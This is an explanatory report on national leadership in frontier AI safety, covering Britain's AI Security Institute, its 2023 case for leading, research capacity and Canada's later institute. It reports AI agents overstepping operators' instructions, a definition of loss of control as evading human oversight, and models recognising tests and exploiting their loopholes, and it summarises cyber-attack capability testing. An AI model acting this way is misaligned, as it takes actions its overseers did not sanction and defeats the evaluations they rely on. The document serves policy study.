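# Why National Governments Take Leadership Roles in Frontier AI Safety

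## Frontier AI safety, safety institutes and what it means for a government to lead

Since 2023, governments in Europe, North America and Asia have set up public bodies to study the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several have presented their country as a leader in that work. To support this claim, they tend to cite good universities and laboratories, AI companies founded at home, public and private money for technology, and conditions that attract more such companies. National security and influence over other countries are also major reasons, although ministers do not always mention them. Britain has argued its case at the greatest length. Its AI Security Institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

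### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data, and a general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing code to answering questions in chemistry. Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on which experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised.

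The definition depends on the date, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, and abilities that only frontier models have today soon appear in other models. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured this delay for hacking skills by comparing closed models, which stay under the developer's control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the measured gap was six to ten months. On those figures, a government that discovers a dangerous hacking ability in a frontier model may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

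Frontier AI safety is work to understand and reduce severe risks from the most advanced AI models, such as misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and loss of human control. It excludes many other concerns about AI, including biased hiring software and the use of copyrighted books as training data. The boundary is not entirely settled. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier, but kept a section on jobs.

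Misuse, in which somebody uses a model to do deliberate harm, is the easier danger to picture. In late November 2026 a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry forced services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office was more careful in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), saying that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. Neither account identified a model, so it is still unknown whether the attackers used frontier AI.

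Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, described a series of incidents over the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In each case, the operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its surroundings, and left it to work for hours or days. The agents then took consequential actions that the operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, reported such incidents, as did the UK institute.

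Whether those incidents count as loss of control depends on how strict the definition is. Bengio and colleagues define it as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for that. If an agent oversteps its instructions and its operators then switch it off, that is a warning by their standard, not a loss of control. The Cabinet Office used a looser definition in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which requires only that an autonomous system evade human oversight. Some of the summer's cases come closer to that. By the end of November the UK institute was telling the prime minister that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it remained "highly uncertain".

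### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its official name. Both the British and the American institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the fullest general account of these bodies, compares the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan. All three were government bodies built around technical expertise, and none had regulatory powers. Their mandates covered only the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. They took their subject from the declaration that governments adopted at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which defined frontier AI as general-purpose models and some specialised systems with harmful capabilities.

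Testing was central to their work. The early British tests examined whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack, whether it could supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, whether it could take long sequences of actions that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards (jailbreaking). The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. Repeating such tests shows how models' capabilities change over time. Narayan told Parliament that, according to the institute's figures, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

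In pre-release testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. Testing is most valuable at this stage because the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. The timing is critical for open-weight models because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. In one example of pre-release testing, Anthropic let the UK institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the American institute received the results. This access was voluntary, meaning that Anthropic granted it by agreement and could have withdrawn it.

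Even when testers have good access to a model, finding no dangerous abilities does not show that it has none. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

Besides testing, Araujo and colleagues identified three functions of the institutes. The first is research, which the institutes do in their own laboratories or fund through grants to outsiders. The UK institute, for instance, has worked on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The second is helping to develop standards, meaning agreed methods for testing and agreed consequences when a model fails. Here the three institutes differed a good deal: the American institute sat inside the national standards agency, the Japanese one planned to examine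 methods without doing its own research and development, and Britain left setting formal standards to a separate hub. The third is cooperation with companies, researchers and other governments. For example, staff of the UK institute form part of the secretariat behind the report by Bengio and colleagues.

All of this describes 2024, and Araujo and colleagues called their account a simplified snapshot. When they wrote, the American institute had around a dozen staff, and only the British one had published substantial work on concrete tests. They did not classify the bodies in Canada, France and Singapore because they considered them too new or too different. The UK institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff, but its lack of regulatory powers still drew complaints in Parliament in November 2026.

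### How an institute differs from a regulator

A safety institute of the 2024 type depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, whereas a regulator can demand information from them, keep their products off the market and fine them if they disobey.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the UK institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also leaves open what happens when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. Currently, the developer's view prevails, because the developer decides whether to release the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 analysis of AI governance, notes that the institute was created by a ministerial decision rather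 than legislation, so a minister can also redirect it without asking Parliament.

Araujo and colleagues thought that safety institutes without regulatory powers could stay small and quick, avoid political fights over an economically important industry, and work more easily with the companies whose models they needed to see. Working closely with those companies also risks capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to scrutinise. They also saw a case for giving institutes regulatory powers, since a regulator with its own technical experts might write better rules.

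The European Union's AI Office is the closest thing to a trial of combining enforcement with evaluation, since it enforces the EU's AI Act and also evaluates general-purpose models. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank CFG declined to call the office a safety institute because it was so unlike the others, and suggested that a body with enforcement duties might find it harder to win companies' trust.

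In practice, a request from a government institute is less voluntary than the law implies. A company that refuses has to consider that the government might legislate, and Araujo and colleagues thought this possibility had probably helped the institutes negotiate access. Britain may now be moving towards compulsion. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

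### Four kinds of leadership

When a minister calls a country a leader in AI safety, the claim could refer to any of four activities.

Convening means bringing other governments together and getting them to agree on something. Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be negotiated while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, is an example. Convening requires diplomatic standing and a lot of a prime minister's time, but a government can do it well without ever examining a model. Testing models requires specialist staff, computing power and, above all, access, which companies often based abroad can grant or refuse. Funding research mostly takes money and people who can spend it well, and it benefits every country that uses the results. Making binding rules requires a legislature willing to pass them and a body able to enforce them.

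Some formal comparisons already assess different kinds of government leadership separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November 2026 index, has separate criteria for national standards, international participation, the existence of a national research body and dedicated research funding, so a country can meet some and not others. Several criteria require only that an arrangement exist. A token grant programme and a very large one would both meet the funding criterion, so the index is a better guide to the kinds of things a government does than to how well it does them.

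Suppose a rich country of six million people, with a long record as a mediator, hosts an AI summit where all forty governments attending sign a declaration that its diplomats drafted. Five of its civil servants work on AI, and none of them can run a test. No developer has offered them a model, so they rely on what foreign institutes publish. The national research council has funded two small projects on AI safety, and no minister has proposed a law. This country leads in convening governments but trails in testing, research and legislation. Progress in one of these areas would not carry over to the others. A tenfold increase in the research budget would give the government no right to see an unreleased model, and a law granting that right would be of little use until the government employed someone who knew how to test one.

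Britain's record is similarly uneven. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the country a global leader in AI security research and noted in the same summary that it has no legislative framework for frontier AI. Both statements can be true, so a reason for leading has to be matched to the kind of leadership it supports. For example, excellent universities may help a country staff a testing team, but they give it no authority over a company.

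### Chronology, April 2023 to December 2026

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes. Japan established its own in February 2024. The EU's AI Office opened in the first half of that year, and in May governments meeting in Seoul agreed to form an international network of institutes. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) listed the network's first meeting for 21 November in San Francisco. France hosted the next summit in February 2025, and the UK institute became the AI Security Institute that month. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026,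 ahead of a summit in India the same month. Burnham became prime minister in July. Narayan reported the summer's AI incidents to Parliament on 7 September, and the British government announced new defences against AI risks on 12 October. The Commons committee published its report on 18 November. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and the next day he called for the Manchester Compact. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December 2026, and the UK institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami that month.

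## The argument for leading, as Britain made it in 2023

Britain made its case for leading on AI safety in June 2023. On 7 June, while Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was in Washington to meet President Joe Biden, the government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave reasons why Britain was a suitable host. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) repeated several of them to a technology industry audience and added others.

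### The evidence

In the release, the government described Britain as a world leader in AI, "ranking third behind the US and China". The AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. Britain and the United States together had seven of the world's top ten research universities. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices there the month before, and Palantir, an American data company with close ties to the military, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. The government also cited its spending, including £100 million for an expert taskforce and £900 million for computing power. It added that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely".

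Sunak also said in his speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He wanted Britain to host a summit and also to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The government did not say what measure put Britain "third". In the speech, Sunak used the same ranking for Britain's 134 "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, which need not be AI companies. The £3.7 billion and the 50,000 jobs come from the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2022* (2023). Consultants identified 3,170 companies for the study, and for 40% of them AI was one part of a broader business. Neither the sector's contribution nor its number of jobs shows how many people in Britain could test a frontier model for dangerous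 abilities. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the contribution at £11.8 billion, and Computer Weekly gave the number of jobs as 86,139. The contribution had tripled in two years, but Britain's fitness to lead on safety probably had not.

The government also changed its stated purpose for the £100 million during the week. On 7 June the taskforce was meant to "help build and adopt" safe AI. On 12 June Sunak cited the same sum as proof that Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other government. Nobody explained how the taskforce would divide the money between building AI products and checking them for danger.

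### Ability, benefit and duty

The government argued that Britain was well equipped to lead (an ability reason), that it would gain from leading (a benefit reason), and that it ought to lead regardless of what it gained (a duty reason).

| Claim in June 2023 | Kind of reason | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Third in AI behind the US and China | Ability | What the ranking measures |
| £3.7 billion and 50,000 jobs | Ability, as the government used it | How much of the work concerns safety |
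| Top universities | Ability | Whether their researchers would work for the state |
| Google DeepMind in London | Ability | Whether the government has any say over a company with an American owner |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic offices, Palantir's headquarters | Ability and benefit | Whether the government would risk upsetting these companies |
| Freedom to act outside the EU | Ability | Whether the government would use it |
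| Economic growth, and becoming the best country for technology firms | Benefit | What happens when growth and safety conflict |
| A "global duty" to ensure safe AI | Duty | Why the duty falls on Britain in particular |

The government moved between these kinds of reason without saying so. Near the top of the release, it said Britain was acting because it had a global duty. A few paragraphs later, it called Britain "well-placed to convene" other countries and cited the size of the British AI industry as proof. It presented Palantir's decision as recognition of British expertise, which is a reason based on ability, but a new headquarters also brings jobs, which are a benefit.

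Sunak's statement that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety" could express any of the three arguments. It could mean that a country that profits from AI owes the world some work on its dangers, that the people who build AI are the best equipped to make it safe, or that the public will only accept AI from a country that takes the dangers seriously, which would make safety good for business. Sunak had just acknowledged public concern and the warnings of AI's pioneers, which suggests he meant a duty, but most of the rest of the speech was about attracting technology companies, and that suggests the business benefit.

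Separating the three kinds of reason is useful because different facts would defeat them. If DeepMind's researchers all moved to California, Britain would lose a reason based on ability but would still have its duties. If hosting summits turned out to attract no investment, Britain would lose a reason based on benefit but keep its expertise. The reasons can also conflict. A government that hopes to win a company's European headquarters has a motive to keep quiet about a test that embarrasses the company. In November 2023, the New Statesman noted the awkwardness of Sunak offering light regulation to attract the headquarters of large AI companies while trying, in the same week, to establish Britain as the world leader on AI regulation.

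### The argument in steps

Neither text sets the argument out in order. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Frontier AI poses severe risks that cross borders, and no country can deal with them alone.
2. Governments therefore need to act together, and one of them has to take the lead.
3. Britain is well placed to lead because of its research, its AI companies, its investment, its alliances and its freedom to act outside the EU.
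4. Britain would gain from leading.
5. A government that is well placed to lead on a serious shared problem ought to do so.

Conclusion: Britain ought to lead on frontier AI safety.

The conclusion follows just as well without the fourth premise, which explains why a government would want the conclusion to be true. The argument relies heavily on the fifth premise, which the government never stated.

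Critics in 2023 attacked the first premise. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote that there had been no breakthrough to justify new regulation, and that the government was neglecting real harms such as algorithmic discrimination. The complaint about neglect was reasonable, but the claim that there had been no breakthrough now looks much weaker, given the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

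The fifth premise is plausible in some cases. If a child is drowning and there is only one strong swimmer on the beach, the swimmer ought to go in, largely because they can swim. But the obligation also depends on how dangerous the water is and whether a lifeguard has already reached the child. For Britain in 2023 the cost was low, since a summit and a £100 million taskforce are small items in a national budget. It was less clear whether others were already doing the job. McBride's *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* (2023) objected that the summit ignored existing bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, but conceded that they had achieved little. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) acknowledged that the field was crowded but pointed out that the summit would have a distinct subject, frontier AI.

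So there was probably a gap, and Britain could afford to help fill it. That is enough for a duty to contribute but not yet a duty to lead, because a country with good researchers could instead lend them to somebody else's institute or pay for part of another government's programme. To justify leading, the government had to show that Britain was a better choice than the alternatives.

### Why Britain, when the United States scores higher?

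The United States was ahead of Britain on nearly every measure that the British government cited. It had more AI companies, investment and computing power, and most of the companies building frontier models were American. McBride called Britain "a minor player" in such models and considered American participation essential to any agreement about them.

Asked in Washington what a mid-sized country could achieve, Sunak replied that "that mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI" (Hughes, 2023, *Sunak announces UK will host AI summit ahead of talks with Biden*). He said that, apart from the United States, few western countries had more expertise. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) reported a similar remark to the BBC, that no democratic country "other than the US" had Britain's strength. These comparisons exclude China but still place the United States ahead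 of Britain, so if the most capable democracy should lead, that would be the United States.

A better reply is that the role available was that of convener. A convener has to be competent enough for the others to take it seriously and acceptable enough for them to attend, but it does not have to be the strongest party. The United States is competent, but it is China's main rival in AI and home to most of the companies whose products were under discussion. The same rivalry makes China less acceptable to the United States. Chatham House made a version of this case in October 2023, suggesting that Britain could broker between the United States, China, the EU and the large technology companies, relying at first on "convening power and example-setting".

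The idea that Britain should convene other countries on AI predates Sunak's government, and it originally rested on Britain's weakness. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes how a House of Lords committee heard in 2018 that Britain had far less AI investment than the United States and China. The committee concluded that the country should find a "realistic role" or become a passive observer. One such role was to convene international discussions on the ethical use of AI, starting with a summit in London by the end of 2019. By 2023 the government was instead citing the size of Britain's AI industry as the reason to lead, which invites an unfavorable comparison with the United States and China.

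If the reply is right, much of the evidence in the release was irrelevant. A leader only needs to be competent enough, and Britain probably was, given its universities and DeepMind's presence in London. (The mediating country of six million people imagined earlier would be acceptable to nearly everyone but not competent enough.) The government needed to show that Britain was acceptable as a leader, but it offered little evidence of this beyond Sunak's recent talks with other leaders and company chiefs. Downing Street even weakened the case by telling reporters that the summit was for "like-minded countries", and a spokesman then had to deny that it was an alliance against China and Russia. Making a summit more acceptable to one side can also make it less acceptable to another. McBride thought that China's inclusion was part of the reason Biden would probably stay away.

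Some evidence also suggested that Britain had less standing than it hoped. Fox News relayed a Politico report that the Biden administration had quietly rebuffed repeated British requests for more dialogue. BNN Bloomberg (2023) judged that Sunak had shown Britain to be the junior partner by seeking Biden's backing for the summit. Britain was still acceptable enough as a host for the United States and China both to attend and sign the summit's declaration. Before the summit, Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, doubted whether Britain could lead for long among such powers. After it, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), Gill called the event a success but thought that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership.

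The reply has two further limits. First, several other countries might also have been competent and acceptable hosts. Japan, for example, held the G7 presidency in 2023 and, as Sanchez-Graells noted, had taken a principles-based approach to AI regulation since 2019. Britain stood out partly because it volunteered, which is a good way to choose between suitable hosts but not evidence of special fitness. Second, the reply covers only convening. It does not support Sunak's larger ambition of making Britain the home of global regulation, because a host has no authority over its guests after the meeting.

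### Leaving the EU as a source of speed

The claim about agility is a reason for making rules that rests on Britain's ability to do so. Outside the EU, Britain could write its own AI law without negotiating it among 27 member states. This was a serious argument in June 2023. The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit*, a round-up of press reaction, quoted the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who cringed at the declaration that Britain should lead the way but thought it might succeed, partly because of Brexit. The EU's AI Act would not come into force for another two years, and lobbying made an independent American regulator unlikely. The Economist's *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023) also saw an opening for pragmatic rules that other medium-sized countries could copy, somewhere between American permissiveness and a European "regulatory warren".

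Leaving the EU also meant that fewer people had to listen to Britain. The EU can shape companies' behaviour worldwide because companies want to sell to its very large market, and Britain no longer helps to write the rules for that market. Britain also lost its place in some talks, such as the meeting in Sweden in May 2023 where American and EU officials discussed AI safeguards. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* treated Britain's exclusion from the Trade and Technology Council, the forum for US-EU meetings, as part of the background to Sunak's trip. Gill observed after the summit that Britain could now offer a flexible alternative to the EU's approach, but one with less practical influence.

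Agility outside the EU explains less of what Britain did than the government implied. No EU rule stops a member state from funding a team of researchers or hosting a summit, as France later did. Ritchie and colleagues point out that ministers had been promising an "agile" approach since 2017, when Britain was still a member. Boris Johnson's government later renamed it "pro-innovation". Leaving did give Britain more legal freedom to set binding rules for AI developers, but it did not use that freedom to act quickly. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but has yet to pass it.

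### How contemporaries judged the bid

Supporters of the bid tended to attach conditions. The most ambitious were Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. In *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), published the day after Sunak's speech, they wrote that Britain had "both the responsibility and opportunity" to lead the world in setting a framework for safe AI. They proposed a national laboratory, Sentinel, to research and test AI and eventually to act as the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator.

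Their paper nonetheless criticized the argument that Britain had the ability to lead. Britain had 1.3% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy, and relied too heavily on DeepMind. The government's advisers had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Most expertise in the newest AI, they argued, was inside the leading companies. A country can therefore have many AI experts while its government has hardly any, and Sunak did not say which he meant by "vast expertise".

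Other sceptics looked at Britain's record at home. Sanchez-Graells found it odd that the government would offer the world a regulatory model its own data protection regulator had criticised, and suspected that the real aim was to help British industry catch up. Gill believed Sunak was sincere and wanted to understand the facts before legislating, but asked whether a government that had not settled its domestic position could lead the development of a global one. The two objections differ in force because the government was claiming two roles. Weak domestic law is a serious handicap for a country that wants others to copy its rules, but matters less for one that wants to bring them together for talks.

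The sharpest complaint was about who was speaking. The five people from outside government quoted in the release were all company executives, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty. Creative Collaboration's *UK's plans for "first global summit" on AI safety draw criticism* (2023) reported that Rachel Coldicutt, who runs a consultancy on technology and social justice, objected that there was "not a single voice from civil society or academia" and nobody who had experienced harm from algorithms. The only mention of civil society in the release came from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Brennan, a start-up founder who supported the bid, complained that small companies were missing too, and that meeting the heads of three big laboratories was not enough.

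In October the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, and two campaign groups put the complaint to Sunak in an open letter, which more than 100 organisations and individuals signed. The signatories said the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while the companies that build frontier systems sought to shape the rules.

Some of this was a disagreement about subject matter, since the signatories wanted to discuss unfair dismissal by algorithm and predictive policing, and the government had chosen frontier AI. A summit on one set of risks does not have to cover them all. The objection about witnesses is harder to answer. Companies that hope for favourable treatment have an interest in praising a government, so their praise is poor evidence of its ability to scrutinise them. The objection also bears on whether Britain was an acceptable convener, since that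 depends on the trust of the people who live with the companies' products as well as the approval of the companies.

### The premises under most strain

The risks in the first premise are easier to argue for now than in 2023. Later events have most weakened the third premise, particularly the assumption that Britain could count on the United States. In June 2023 the government wrote of "joint leadership" with Washington in the technologies of the future, and its plan for testing depended on models from companies that were mostly American. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described the underlying expectation that closeness to Washington would guarantee access to frontier technology and a seat at the top table for British AI institutions. It concluded in July 2026 that a strategy resting on that alone "looks less sensible with every passing day".

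The same analysts thought that the UK institute gave Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". This is a better reason to think Britain was able to lead than most of those in the release, but the institute did not exist in June 2023, and Britain gained it only by acting on the argument for leading.

Sunak, who now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, is an unexpected critic of the benefit premise. In an interview with Elliott (2026), *Rishi Sunak On AI*, he argued that a country need not invent a technology to gain the most from it. The printing press came from Mainz, but the Dutch became the world's publishers. If he is right, most of the economic gain comes from using AI widely, and a country could have it without leading on safety.

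## Research strength

Research strength is a country's capacity to produce new knowledge about AI, and as a reason for leading on safety, it concerns a country's ability to lead. In June 2023 the British government cited the country's top universities as a reason for Britain to lead, and Canada's government has made a similar case about its scientists. The term covers universities and laboratories, the people who train there, the far smaller number who specialise in safety, and the government's ability to hire any of them. A country can be strong in some of these areas and weak in others. In early June 2023 Britain had Google DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge, while the ministry in charge of AI policy employed one frontier AI researcher.

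### What testing requires

Universities matter mostly because they supply people. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argues that talent is Britain's best chance of competing with richer rivals, partly because AI researchers often stay in the country where they earned their degree. Universities can also lend senior staff to a government for a few years. Their graduates have the general skills that any testing team needs, such as writing reliable code, running models at scale and analysing the results.

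Those skills are not enough for expertise in safety. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network on its own. A good AI engineer can connect the model to a simulated network and record what happens. But if the model stops a third of the way through, someone has to work out whether it lacked the hacking skill, lost track of a long plan, refused to continue, or would have succeeded with better instructions and more computing time. Even good behaviour throughout needs interpreting, because the model may have recognised the test. A researcher who has spent ten years making image recognition more accurate may never have faced these questions.

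In an advert for a research post, the UK's AI Security Institute listed knowledge of model evaluations and of AI safety research as separate criteria from knowledge of how frontier models are designed and trained. Testing models also requires specialists from outside AI, because a machine-learning researcher cannot usually judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

### How Britain brought researchers into government

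Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK institute. In its first progress report (2023), he wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) initially had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had more than 50 years of experience between them. Seven weeks later, the Taskforce put the total at 150 years.

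Combined years of experience are an imprecise measure of research strength, since 50 years could mean five veterans or twenty-five near-beginners. Later reports counted people instead. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* recorded 23 new researchers since October 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers at the end of its first year. It now has over 100 technical staff, though that may include engineers who do no research.

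At first the taskforce borrowed much of its expertise. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment. For specialised work the taskforce used outside groups such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for dangerous autonomy. Its own recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three Californian AI safety research organisations. British universities supplied some of the leaders, but much of the safety expertise came from companies and from abroad.

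To grow beyond a borrowed team, the institute needed to change how the civil service hires. Appointments normally require fair and open competition, which takes time. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the candidates the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the institute asked for such exemptions, and DSIT argued that the team had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

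The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people if the type of role and the selection method met set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, then raised the allowance and later offered the arrangement to other organisations. Exceptions carry a risk of favouritism, so the Commission also publishes those it approves for senior posts.

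The AI Security Institute has also placed research jobs outside the standard civil service pay framework for digital and data work. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists technical pay as a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which staff can spend as they like. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary. Technical posts are open to almost all nationalities, while other posts follow the usual civil service nationality rules.

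Recruiting from abroad has a limit, because some jobs require security vetting, and the highest level usually requires at least ten years of residence in Britain. A newly arrived researcher could design a test of hacking skills but might have to wait a decade for work that draws on the most sensitive intelligence. People who have lived in Britain for years are hard to replace in such posts, so universities at home give a government an advantage that it cannot quickly match by recruiting abroad.

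### What the staff have built

The institute's ministry, DSIT, says it has become the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that the institute's staff had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. DSIT is not a neutral judge of its own institute, so others' adoption of the institute's tools is better evidence of its research strength.

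Inspect, its open-source software for running tests, is the clearest example. The user supplies a set of tasks, a method for presenting them to the model, including any tools it may use, and a rule for scoring the answers, and can then run the same test on many models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that several other national institutes use Inspect, including the American one. Shared software lets one government repeat another's test and check the result. Other countries also need less research strength, because a small team can start from British work.

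The AI Security Institute's staff used such tools to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a two-part study from the summer of 2026, is the source of the four-to-seven-month gap reported earlier.

In the first part, models attempted 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 required some technical background, and the hardest eight usually required a decade or more of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

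The second part tested models on long attacks. Researchers built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a model had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. The headline gap of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the institute gave the long attacks less weight because it had fewer of them.

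Cost may matter to an attacker as much as the delay. A full run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly interfered, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task until the testers asked again.

The simulated networks had no defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could defeat a well-protected company. The study also compared open models only with closed ones released up to February 2026, which excluded Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two closed models appeared in April and made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and the researchers declined to predict how soon open models would match them. A later joint test with the US centre suggests that catching up may take a while. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide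 margin* reported that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

The summer comparison covered only models that developers had already released, so the institute needed skilled staff and computing time but no special access. Research strength can be largely enough for this sort of work. Testers who want to find the same abilities before release also need the developer's permission.

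Employing experts has also affected policy. When the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026, he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An academic with the same worries would have found it harder to get that hearing. Parliament's access to the experts has been slower. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained in a September 2026 letter to the institute that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

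### Canada: strong research, a later institute

Research strength alone is not enough to make a government lead on frontier AI safety. Canada was not among the first to lead, although Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montréal did much of the founding work on deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple units on large amounts of data. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. In 2017 Canada also became the first country to adopt a national AI strategy, according to CIFAR, the research organisation that runs it.

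The government relied heavily on this record when it launched the Canadian institute on 12 November 2024, a year after Britain and the United States had announced theirs. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the country had 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers, the second-largest share of any country, and had published the most AI papers per person in the G7 since 2019. The government did not explain who counted as top-tier. Like the British figures, these numbers covered AI research in general.

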